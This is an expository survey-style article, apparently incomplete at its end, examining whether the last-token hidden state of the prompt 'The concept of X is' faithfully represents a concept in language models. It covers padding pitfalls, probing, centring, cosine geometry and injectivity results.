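# Does the last token of "The concept of X is" represent the concept X in a language model?

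## The method and four meanings of "faithful"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, the network turns each piece of the text into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and revises the vector layer by layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, often want one vector for each concept, such as justice or dog. A common method is to put the concept's name into a fixed sentence such as "The concept of justice is", run the sentence through the model, and keep the vector at the last word, "is". Researchers then treat this vector as the model's representation of justice and compare it with other vectors, train classifiers on it, or add it back into the model to change what the model writes.

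The fixed wording around the concept word is the frame (some authors write "template" or "carrier sentence"). The method is appealing largely because it takes one run of the model per concept and needs no labelled data. It is less clear whether the vector represents the concept. No published study appears to have tested this exact frame systematically, so the evidence comes from close variants that use other wordings, reading positions or models. The answer also depends on what "represents" means, since researchers use the word for at least four different claims.

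### From a sentence to a vector

The models are decoder-only transformers, like those in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most tokenizers keep a common English word whole and attach the preceding space to it, so "The concept of justice is" usually becomes five tokens, one per word. Many models also add a special start token at the front. The model assigns each token a starting vector and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the five word tokens yield 160 hidden states. The recipe keeps the last token's hidden state from one layer or from each layer.

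Each layer adds something to a hidden state and leaves the rest in place. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, the update comes, slightly simplified, to

$$h_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell^t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell^t$$

where $h_\ell^t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At every position, an attention head computes a weight for each position it may draw on; the weights sum to one, and the head adds a mix of transformed vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights.

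Decoder-only models use causal attention, so the hidden state at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. In "The concept of justice is", the hidden states at "The", "concept" and "of" are the same whichever concept follows, so they contain no information about justice. The hidden state at "justice" can depend on "The concept of" but not on "is". Only the hidden state at "is" can depend on the entire prompt.

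After the last layer the model turns a hidden state into a prediction. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the next token, and $g(y)$ is a vector that the model stores for the vocabulary token $y$. In the running example, $f(x)$ is the hidden state at "is". The model computes this vector, including any information it holds about justice, to predict the word after "is".

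### Why researchers read the last token

A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists two common choices, the last token or the average over the tokens of the model's response. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens in a text is called mean pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares it with reading the last token, for text that the model itself has written. Many studies don't make this comparison. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, reads the last position in all its experiments.

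Researchers usually choose the last token because they expect it to carry information from the whole text. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reads the last token of short descriptions in Llama 2 and Gemma models because it is "generally believed to integrate information from all preceding tokens". Causal attention allows the last position to draw on every earlier token, but how much it takes from each depends on learned weights, so the claim that it does integrate information from all of them needs evidence.

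Zhao and colleagues took the convention from *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), which also contains the closest known precursor to the frame. Its template gives the model a text followed by "The amount of … is", with a concept such as truthfulness or happiness in the gap. Zou and colleagues read the last token by default, but they also call the concept's own token a natural place to read. On a utility estimation task, the concept token gave high accuracy in middle layers, and the last token did so in middle and later layers.

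The 2023 template resembles "The concept of justice is", but it keeps the concept fixed and changes the text before it. The method extracts a direction from the differences between texts, so the hidden state at "is" has to reflect how much happiness a particular text contains. With "The concept of X is", X itself changes, there is no text to assess, and the researcher uses the vector more or less raw. Good results with the 2023 template are encouraging for the newer one, but they concern a different quantity.

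A last token can also carry information that has little to do with any concept. In the translation prompts of *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), the last token is a quotation mark, and its hidden state seems mainly to mark where the translated word should go.

### How code can read the wrong vector

Before any of this matters, the program has to fetch the right hidden state, and several ordinary mistakes prevent that.

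The most common mistake involves padding. A program that processes many prompts at once adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. "The concept of justice is" has five tokens and "The concept of civil disobedience is" has at least six. If the program pads on the right and then takes the last position, it gets "is" for the longest prompts and a padding token for all the others. This is easy to miss because a padding token that follows the prompt can still draw on it through attention, so its hidden state varies with the concept and may give plausible results.

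Padding on the left puts "is" at the end of every row, but the program must pass a mask that excludes the padding from the attention computation. If the mask is missing in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library, the model treats padding as real input, as Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. To measure the effect, they put between 1 and 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of 128 ordinary instructions, for ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and compared the hidden states with those from the unpadded instructions. Similarity dropped markedly in Llama 2 7B and 13B and in two small Qwen models, and less in the rest.

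Padding errors would distort the concept vectors of short words more than those of long words, because short words get more padding. A comparison between short and long words would then partly measure padding. In models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, left padding also shifts the position of every real token unless the code corrects it. The simplest safeguard is to run a few prompts without padding and check that their vectors match those from the batch.

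A trailing space causes a similar problem. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in "is" plus a space typically gains a sixth token containing only the space, and the program reads that token instead. With chat models, the software wraps the user's text in a fixed format, with a marker that closes the user's turn and usually others that open the assistant's. The last token then belongs to the format, and its hidden state is used to start a reply to an odd, unfinished message rather than to continue the sentence.

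Concepts that span several tokens are mostly a problem for the rival method, which reads the word-token vector, the hidden state at the concept word itself. Zou and colleagues give the example "truth-ful-ness" and suggest using either the most representative token or the mean over all three. Using the final-token vector (the hidden state at the last real token of the prompt, here "is") avoids this choice because the prompt ends in a single "is" however many tokens the concept takes up.

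Such details can affect a result more than the effect under study does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a method for telling whether a model registers that it is under test. The method takes the average hidden state over prompts that announce an evaluation, subtracts the average over ordinary prompts, and scores how well the resulting direction separates new cases. Noël wrote 12 versions of the code that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers count, how start and whitespace tokens are treated, truncation, and the newline convention. On four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single component and more than ten times as much as the model under study. Noël averaged over tokens, so this percentage does not carry over to final-token vectors. Even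 so, a study that doesn't report the layer, the padding side or the chat format omits details that may have produced its result.

### A sentence about a notion

Even when the code is correct, it remains unclear what the sentence elicits from the model. "The concept of dog is" refers to a notion, whereas "The dog barked" refers to an animal. The natural continuations of the first are definitions and judgments, such as that the concept is complex, old, or central to something. The hidden state at the end of such a sentence may hold a lot of information about how people discuss the notion, and less of what the model uses when a dog appears in a story.

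The frame also suits some words better than others. "The concept of justice is" is ordinary English, while "The concept of dog is" sounds odd. If the vectors for abstract and concrete words fall into two groups, the odd phrasing could explain part of the gap between them.

Ambiguous words are a further difficulty. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) notes that in experiments with people, one word can map onto several concepts, and the researcher should make clear which one is meant. The frame does this fairly well for "justice", since it almost rules out the sense of "judge", but it doesn't show which sense of "bank" is meant.

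### Four claims

Suppose the code is right and the vector really is the hidden state at "is". Someone who calls it a faithful representation of justice may be claiming any of the following:

1. *Identification.* The vector picks out justice from among other concepts.
2. *Structure.* Distances between vectors match relations between concepts, so that justice lies nearer to fairness than to gravel.
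3. *Stability.* The result survives a change of frame, for example to "When people speak of justice, they mean".
4. *Use.* The model relies on this vector, or on what it holds, when it deals with justice.

Identification is the cheapest. A hidden state that kept nothing except the spelling of the concept word would pass. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from hidden states:

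$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, the training procedure fits $W$ and $b$, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. With a fixed frame there is a catch. The model produces exactly one vector for "The concept of justice is", so there is no second example of justice on which to test a probe. Probes in this setting therefore predict properties that many concepts share, such as whether a concept is concrete or abstract, and researchers test them on concepts that they held back from training.

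A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. Barez and colleagues explain that the standard precaution is a control task, in which the same probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference, called selectivity, is the part of the accuracy that can be attributed to the hidden states. Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that later layers use it.

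Decoding needs no labels. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to rank the vocabulary tokens. Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a second prompt designed to make the model express the state's content in words. According to Barez and colleagues, both methods have known weaknesses. The logit lens relies on middle layers already using the same format as the last one. Patchscopes places a hidden state where it would not normally occur, which can distort the answer.

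Structure demands more than identification, and one family of philosophical theories takes correspondence of structure to be what representation consists in. To test it one needs a distance. The standard measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Single values are hard to interpret, partly because vectors from one frame resemble each other whatever the concepts. Researchers therefore often compare whole patterns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the similarity of every pair of concepts, 4,950 pairs for 100 concepts, sets beside it a second table over the same pairs, such as human similarity ratings, and correlates the two. The outcome depends on the second table. People's ratings, a dictionary's hierarchy and the model's own answers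 need not agree about which concepts are close, so a claim about structure should name its yardstick.

Without stability across wordings, the other results are as much about the sentence as about the concept. Noël's experiment shows how badly stability can fail. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings on separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, but two built from different pairs of wordings, supposedly for the same concept, had a cosine of 0.37. Reading the last token instead of averaging gave similar results, with cosines of 0.98 within a pair of wordings and 0.35 across pairs. These directions are differences of averages for the concept of being evaluated, and the wordings varied more than most concept frames do, so the vector for justice may well be more stable. Even so, a high cosine within one frame is not evidence that the direction will be the same in another.

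The word "faithful" has no settled meaning in this literature. Zhao and colleagues, for example, call their concept vectors faithful when vectors from resampled data are similar and classify new examples correctly. This is close to identification with a measure of consistency added, and it does not involve changing the frame or testing use.

### What it takes for the model to use the vector

Use is what people most often have in mind when they say "the model's concept of justice", and it is the meaning philosophers have worked on longest. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments on language models. Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, which makes the vector at "is" a representation by definition and leaves nothing to test. Harding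 wants a sense of the word that can explain why a model succeeds or fails at a task, and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and it is possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to misrepresent the property.

On this account, hidden states contain information about something if a probe can decode it on unseen inputs. The information belongs to the whole set of hidden states across a task's inputs, because a single vector is informative only relative to some way of decoding the set. So the vector for justice can represent something only as part of a set that also contains the vectors for mercy, gravel and the other concepts.

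Testing for use requires an intervention. The experimenter alters the hidden state so that probes become less certain about the property, leaves other information as intact as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse *in the expected way*. Harding illustrates the last condition with a model that must supply a verb after "the man with the children". If the hidden state encodes that the subject is singular, erasing this should move the model from "is" towards an even split between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would show only that the edit had disturbed something else.

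To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter edits the hidden state in the other direction. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the hidden state towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, the result supports that suspicion.

Two papers drop the third criterion, misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has close counterparts to information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding's notion is relative to a task, which it says a general account should avoid.

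Specifying the task is useful for concept vectors, because the claim that a model uses such a vector is ambiguous without it. If the task is to complete "The concept of justice is", the model surely uses the hidden state at "is", since it computes the next word from that state, though it may not use everything the state contains about justice. If the task is to summarise a court report, the prompt contains no such frame and the vector never arises. Part of the vector might still recur, such as a direction or a cluster of features that the model also computes when justice comes up in other text. This broader claim is usually the interesting one, but a test on the frame alone cannot establish it.

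Three kinds of intervention are common. The first removes information. If a probe has found a direction $w$ for some property, the experimenter subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and looks for damage. Damage suggests that the model needed the information. The absence of damage settles little, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route.

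Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One could take the hidden state at "is" from a run on "The concept of justice is", put it in the same place in a run on "The concept of mercy is", and see whether the model then describes justice. If it does, the copied vector held enough information to change the subject of the continuation. The result depends on the layer. In late layers, it is weak evidence that the vector represents justice, because by then the vector may hold little more than the next word.

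Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is writing and checks whether the text drifts towards the concept. Some steering work takes its vectors from a related prompt, "Tell me about X". Success shows that the vector can push the model towards the concept, but not that the model ordinarily gets there the same way. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that one direction can switch a chat model's refusal of harmful requests on and off, but that other structures inside the model may also contribute to it.

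## What the architecture implies about the last token

Part of the answer follows from the transformer architecture alone. The architecture limits the routes by which information about justice can reach "is", and it largely determines what distances between the vectors measure at the last layer.

### How information about X reaches "is"

The vector at "is" initially contains no information about the concept. It is the model's stored embedding for the token "is", which is the same whatever comes before it. (In models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, the vector also depends on how many tokens the concept has, but on nothing else about the concept.) The final-token vectors for justice, mercy and gravel are therefore identical before the first layer, and any later differences between them must come through attention.

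In the first layer, the attention heads at "is" can use only the starting embedding of "justice", which represents the word without its context. From the second layer on, they can use a hidden state at "justice" that already reflects "The concept of". Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the word-token vector for "justice" is the same in "The concept of justice is" and "The concept of justice has changed", while the final-token vectors of those two prompts can differ a great deal.

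The attention weights from "is" sum to one, so weight on other positions leaves less for the concept word. Language models tend to put surplus weight on a few uninformative positions, usually the first token of the text, and that weight adds no information about the concept at "is".

Information can also reach a later position indirectly, through the tokens in between. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this from a token's direct influence on that position. "The concept of X is" has the advantage of placing a one-token concept directly before "is". In "The concept of civil disobedience is", information about "civil" can also pass through "disobedience". A frame with a longer ending, such as "The concept of justice can be described as", adds many more indirect routes. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models complete factual sentences,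 shows that models use such routes. When the researchers blocked attention from the words describing the relation to the subject, those words' contribution to the answer changed markedly, so they had carried some information about the subject.

The transfer seems to happen at particular depths. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced a test called attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measures how far the probability of the model's prediction falls. Critical information from the relation words reached the last position in earlier layers than critical information from the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) ran the test on factual prompts in English and other languages and found that the large drops came from blocking attention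 to either the relation words or the subject in layers 10 to 20. Unlike a factual prompt, "The concept of justice is" has no single right answer, and the layer numbers will vary with the model. Still, these results are a reason to doubt vectors taken from "is" in the first few layers, where little information about X may have reached that position.

### Four parts of a hidden state

Suppose a researcher runs many concepts through several frames and keeps the final-token vector from one layer each time. The vector for frame $f$ and concept $c$ then splits into four parts:

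$$h_{f,c} = \mu + a_f + b_c + r_{f,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. The frame part $a_f$ is the mean over all concepts in frame $f$, minus $\mu$. The concept part $b_c$ is the mean over all frames for concept $c$, minus $\mu$. The interaction $r_{f,c}$ is the remainder, which depends on the particular pairing of frame and concept.

A two-way analysis of variance splits a table of measurements in this way. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split hidden states the same way, using the position in the text and the text itself as the two factors. On web text, the position part was large in GPT-2 (a relative size of 0.84, where 1 is the size of the full set of centred vectors) and small in Llama 2 (0.14). The position and text parts were almost at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05, and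 somewhat less so in Llama 2, at 0.19. We can't tell from these figures how large the frame part or the interaction is for concept prompts, but the differences between GPT-2 and Llama 2 suggest that the answer for one model may not hold for another.

Some of what concept prompts share comes from the token "is" itself. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the hidden states of each vocabulary token over all its occurrences in a corpus. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, they could predict how these averages change from layer to layer using only the starting embeddings, the weights and average attention patterns. So "is" has a typical hidden state at every layer, and its hidden state after "The concept of justice" is a variation on that. The other words of the frame account for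 more of what the prompts share.

The architecture also gives good reason to expect the frame and the concept to interact. In the simplest case, a head's attention weight from "is" to the concept word depends only on the frame, and the vector it reads there depends only on the concept. The head's contribution is the product of the two, which can't be written as a frame term plus a concept term. In practice, the attention weight also depends on the concept, and the vector also depends on the words before the concept. The nonlinear MLPs and the normalisation steps between layers, which rescale each vector by its own size, mix the two further. The size of the interaction is an empirical question.

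Centring means subtracting the average vector of many words in the same frame. By the definitions above,

$$h_{f,c} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c'} h_{f,c'} = b_c + r_{f,c}$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts. The overall mean and the frame part cancel exactly, and the interaction stays. With a single frame there is no way to tell $b_c$ from $r_{f,c}$, so a researcher who has only "The concept of X is" cannot separate what belongs to dog from what belongs to dog in a slightly odd sentence. That takes other frames.

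### What a shared part does to cosine similarity

A large shared part makes everything look alike. Suppose that $\mu + a_f$ has length 10, that two concepts have concept parts of length 1, at right angles to the shared part and to each other, and that there is no interaction. The dot product of the two vectors is $10^2 = 100$ and each has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{101}$, so

$$\cos = \frac{100}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

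Two unrelated concepts thus appear nearly identical, but their cosine is 0 once the researcher removes the shared part. If the concept parts have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the raw cosine is $(100 + \rho)/101$. This is 0.98 for opposite concept parts and 1 for identical ones, so the raw cosine varies by only 0.02 across all possible relations between two concepts.

This compression would be harmless if only the order of the similarities mattered and all concept parts were equally long. When their lengths differ, the order can change. Take two concepts whose parts point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 3. Their raw cosine is $103/(\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{109}) \approx 0.982$, lower than the 0.990 of the unrelated pair above. Without the shared part, their cosine would be 1 and the unrelated pair's would be 0. An RSA on raw cosines could therefore reverse the relations between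 concepts even if the hidden states contained them perfectly.

Centring estimates the shared part by averaging the vectors of the words being compared, and with only two words it fails completely. Their average lies halfway between them, so subtracting it leaves two opposite vectors of equal length. Their cosine is always −1, whether the words are synonyms or as unrelated as "justice" and "gravel". For $n$ unrelated concepts whose concept-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, the centred cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.5 for three concepts and about −0.01 for a hundred.

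The choice of words in the list matters as well as their number. If every word names an animal, the average contains whatever the animals have in common, and centring removes that shared part from each vector. A centred vector therefore describes a concept relative to the list, so a study that reports centred similarities should also report the list.

### The uneven spread of real hidden states

Real hidden states do have large shared parts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found it well away from zero in almost every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was close to 1. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy, and for some years they usually pictured a model's vectors as all lying in a narrow cone.

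Later work has complicated that picture. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews research showing that embeddings, the vectors a model stores for its vocabulary, are spread almost evenly around their own centre. Most of the apparent cone came from a common shift away from the origin, which one analysis traced to Adam, the standard training algorithm. The causes are less clear for hidden states. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that attention itself favours an uneven spread, but its evidence is correlational and it does not claim to establish causes. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues against regarding the unevenness simply as a defect, because some of the measures behind the early findings are brittle and a perfectly even spread is not always compatible with the clusters that a linear classifier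 needs.

Centring removes a shift that all the vectors share. For example, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped hidden states from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters. The mean cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards. But centring doesn't remove every distortion. A few coordinates can dominate a similarity measure while contributing little to what the model does, and Adler and colleagues found that their predictions improved when they left such coordinates out of vectors they had already centred.

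A mean cosine near zero shows that the bias is gone, but the remaining similarities may still be wrong. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) relates similarities between hidden states to models' behaviour on word-association tasks. The raw vectors already did reasonably well, and centring raised the average peak share of variance explained only modestly, from 0.665 to 0.691.

The results in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) are more worrying, and they come from a setup close to the concept frame. Robbani took final-token vectors from Mistral-7B for short descriptions of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and checked whether distances between the vectors matched differences between the groups' answers in American opinion surveys. With one template, the average vector was 0.95 times as long as a typical vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, their mean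 cosine is about 0.9 and the part they share is roughly three times as long as the rest. Centring raised the correlation with the survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 across all groups. But the groups fell into six types, such as age by party and race by religion, and centring lowered the correlation within each of the three types that Robbani checked. Robbani attributes the overall gain to differences in scale between the types.

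With a list that mixes abstract and concrete words, centring might likewise improve the overall correlation with human ratings while worsening the arrangement within each group. The algebra shows that centring removes the frame part, but not that the result is a better map of concepts. That has to be checked, preferably within groups of similar words.

### At the last layer, distances compare predictions

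At the last layer one can say exactly what the final-token vector encodes. As Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, point out, the prediction of the next token usually depends only on the normalised hidden state at the last position. Call this state $y$, and let $w_v$ be the vector that the model stores for vocabulary token $v$. Taking the logarithm of the standard prediction formula then gives

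$$\log p_v = w_v^\top y - \log Z$$

where $w_v^\top y$ is the token's score, called a logit, and $Z$ is the sum in the formula's denominator. The term $\log Z$ is the same for every token, so subtracting the average over the vocabulary removes it:

$$\log p_v - \overline{\log p} = (w_v - \bar{w})^\top y$$

There is one such equation per vocabulary token. Stack the left-hand sides into a vector $q$ and the differences $w_v - \bar{w}$ into the rows of a matrix $\tilde{W}$, and the equations become $q = \tilde{W} y$. If the columns of $\tilde{W}$ are linearly independent (that is, the matrix has full rank), only one $y$ fits:

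$$y = (\tilde{W}^\top \tilde{W})^{-1}\, \tilde{W}^\top q$$

Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so the condition is plausible, though it should be checked for any particular model. Where it holds, the normalised state at "is" and the next-token probabilities contain the same information. Two concepts then have the same vector exactly when the model assigns the same next-token probabilities to both prompts. Distances between final-layer vectors therefore reflect differences in predicted continuations, such as "a", "not" or "central", rather than differences in definition. Two unrelated concepts may be close together if people describe them in similar terms.

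Even this comparison is not unique. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) describes the vector as a coordinate for the next-token distribution and notes that accurate prediction generally does not determine which coordinate system a model uses. Consider the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Multiply their first coordinate by 3, and divide the first coordinate of every $w_v$ by 3. Every prediction stays the same, but the vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. A similar change is possible in real models because the final normalisation typically ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, and one could move part of that factor into the $w_v$ without changing the model's output. Training a model to predict well therefore does not by itself determine cosine similarity.

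Context vectors that reflect which words can come next can also reflect meaning, if the sentence frame is suitable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied a toy language of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After training, the vectors for contexts such as "The organism that grows roots is" clustered by meaning, with plant attributes apart from animal attributes, though the model had not been given these categories. The clusters followed from a table of which words can follow each context. The strongest pattern in that table was that plant and animal attributes have different continuations. The analysis is an idealisation. It treats the context vectors as free to take any value and gives them at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whereas real language models have fewer.

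The toy frame and the concept frame both end in "is", but in the toy frame the next word has to name the organism. After "The concept of justice is", the model is likely to put most of the probability on words such as "a" and "not", which can follow almost any concept. On this analysis, a frame that makes the model name a category or a defining property next should give a more meaningful final-layer geometry.

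A distribution over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens can still carry a lot of information about X, even if "a" is the most likely next word for every concept. Words such as "fair" or "legal" may have small probabilities after "The concept of justice is" and far smaller ones after "The concept of gravel is". The derivation above uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand changes $q$ as much as a rise from 5% to 50%. Experiments also support this, since researchers have trained networks to reconstruct prompts, at least approximately, from next-token probabilities alone. The final-layer vector may well contain a lot about justice, in the form of what the model would say next about it.

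The derivation applies only after the last layer. In earlier layers, any tokens that follow can attend to the hidden state at "is", so the model may store information there that helps predict words further on. It doesn't have to, because later tokens can also attend directly to "justice". After the last layer, no other position can attend to the state, so it is used only to predict the next token. This is a reason to use middle layers when looking for more than the next word, although the model may start preparing its output well before the last layer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) left the last prompt token out of one comparison because, in its chat-formatted prompts, that token mostly carried features related to preparing a reply.

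### Distinct prompts, distinct vectors

Two theoretical results seem to conflict on how much information about a prompt is kept in the last token's state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different last-token states, while Barbero and colleagues prove that some different prompts produce states that are arbitrarily close.

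Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. In a standard transformer this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. They then construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one, and they show that any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this.

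They also checked for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, around five billion pairs, and found no two states closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt exactly needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work. Recovery is much easier with a fixed frame, because one can run every candidate concept through the frame and see which vector matches.

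Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy whose last token is repeated once more. If the positional information fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, and eventually they differ by less than the computer's rounding error. In Gemma 7B, prompts with long runs of ones came near this point at a length of around 50. Reaching it with varied digits took longer prompts, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

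The two theorems are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and a fixed maximum length, and show that the distance is never zero. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow, and show that the distance can become too small to matter. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on samples of ordinary text and found no collisions at normal precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding to 4 bits. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart moved closer together as the prompts got longer. Concept prompts don't typically involve long runs of repeated tokens or 4-bit hidden states, so outright collapse should not be a problem for anyone who uses "The concept of X is".

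Barbero and colleagues also study a more gradual loss, known as over-squashing. They derive an upper bound on how much a change in one input token can affect the final state. The bound is a sum over all the paths from that token to the last position, each weighted by the attention along it. Earlier tokens have more paths. In a 32-layer model with the five-token frame, "is" has one path to itself, "justice" has 32 (one for each layer at which its information could move to "is"), and "The" has 52,360. On this count, the fixed words before the concept have far more paths to the last position than the concept does.

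The bound supports only a weak conclusion because it is an upper limit. More paths allow more influence but don't show that there is any, and most paths may have tiny weights. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) objects that this leaves out the part of attention that determines which tokens get weight, which is how a trained model could single out "justice". Barbero and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and maintain that their main points do not depend on it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) goes further, calling the last token provably the most over-squashed. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) uses a similar bound to compare last-token reading with mean pooling. When the concept is one step away from "is", there is little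 reason to expect its identity to be lost before it reaches the last token.

### Why recoverable information does not make the geometry faithful

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that last-token states "faithfully encode the full input" and are therefore a sound basis for probing. This is right as far as identifying the concept goes, because the vector at "is" almost certainly differs for every concept, and one can in principle work out which concept produced it. But this is not evidence that the vectors have structure, that they are stable, or that the model uses them.

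The simplest reason is that the theorem also holds for an untrained network. With random weights, a transformer already gives justice, mercy and gravel different vectors, although it has learned nothing about any of them. Different vectors therefore can't show that a trained model has a concept of justice. A cryptographic hash function also turns practically every text into a different code. Anyone with a list of candidate texts can find the one that matches a code, but the codes for similar texts are no more alike than the codes for unrelated ones.

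The measurements of separation don't account for meaning either. Nikolaou and colleagues count any distance above $10^{-6}$ as a success, but a distance near that threshold could be far too small to affect a cosine. Von Strauss relates the distance between two vectors to the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. By that count, "The concept of justice is" is as far from "The concept of fairness is" as from "The concept of gravel is", since each pair differs in one token. In a faithful structure, the first pair would be closer together, and neither study tests for that.

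The guarantee also covers only vectors that come from prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that transformer components are not invertible on arbitrary inputs, even though a model can be invertible in practice on real text. A centred vector, or an average over several frames, is usually not the hidden state of any prompt, so the guarantee does not cover it.

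Robbani's data show that a hidden state can contain information about how concepts relate that its cosine similarities largely miss. Robbani examined both the full hidden states and the output of each attention head at the last token. For groups defined by religion and party, the best full hidden state had a correlation of 0.26 with the survey data, and the best single head had 0.60. Picking the best of 1,024 heads inflates the second figure, but when Robbani applied the same correction to both, a gap remained, at 0.17 against 0.44. The hidden state is a running sum of what all the heads and MLPs add, so it includes that head's output, but a cosine over the whole vector also includes everything else. A linear probe could learn to ignore the other contributions, which raw cosine similarity has no way to do. A poor match between cosines and human judgements therefore does not show that the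 model lacks the structure in those judgements.

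## Tests against human judgements and the model's own answers

People have rated tens of thousands of English words for properties such as concreteness, pleasantness, and the age at which people learn them. If the vector for justice contains what the model has learned about justice, a probe should be able to predict such ratings from it, and words that people find similar should have similar vectors. One can also ask the model which words go together and check whether its choices match the distances between the words' vectors.

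The studies closest to reading the last token of "The concept of X is" all differ from it in an important way. Some use a similar prompt but read the vector at the word's own token. Others read the last token, but their prompts call for one particular answer.

### Human ratings of 58 word properties

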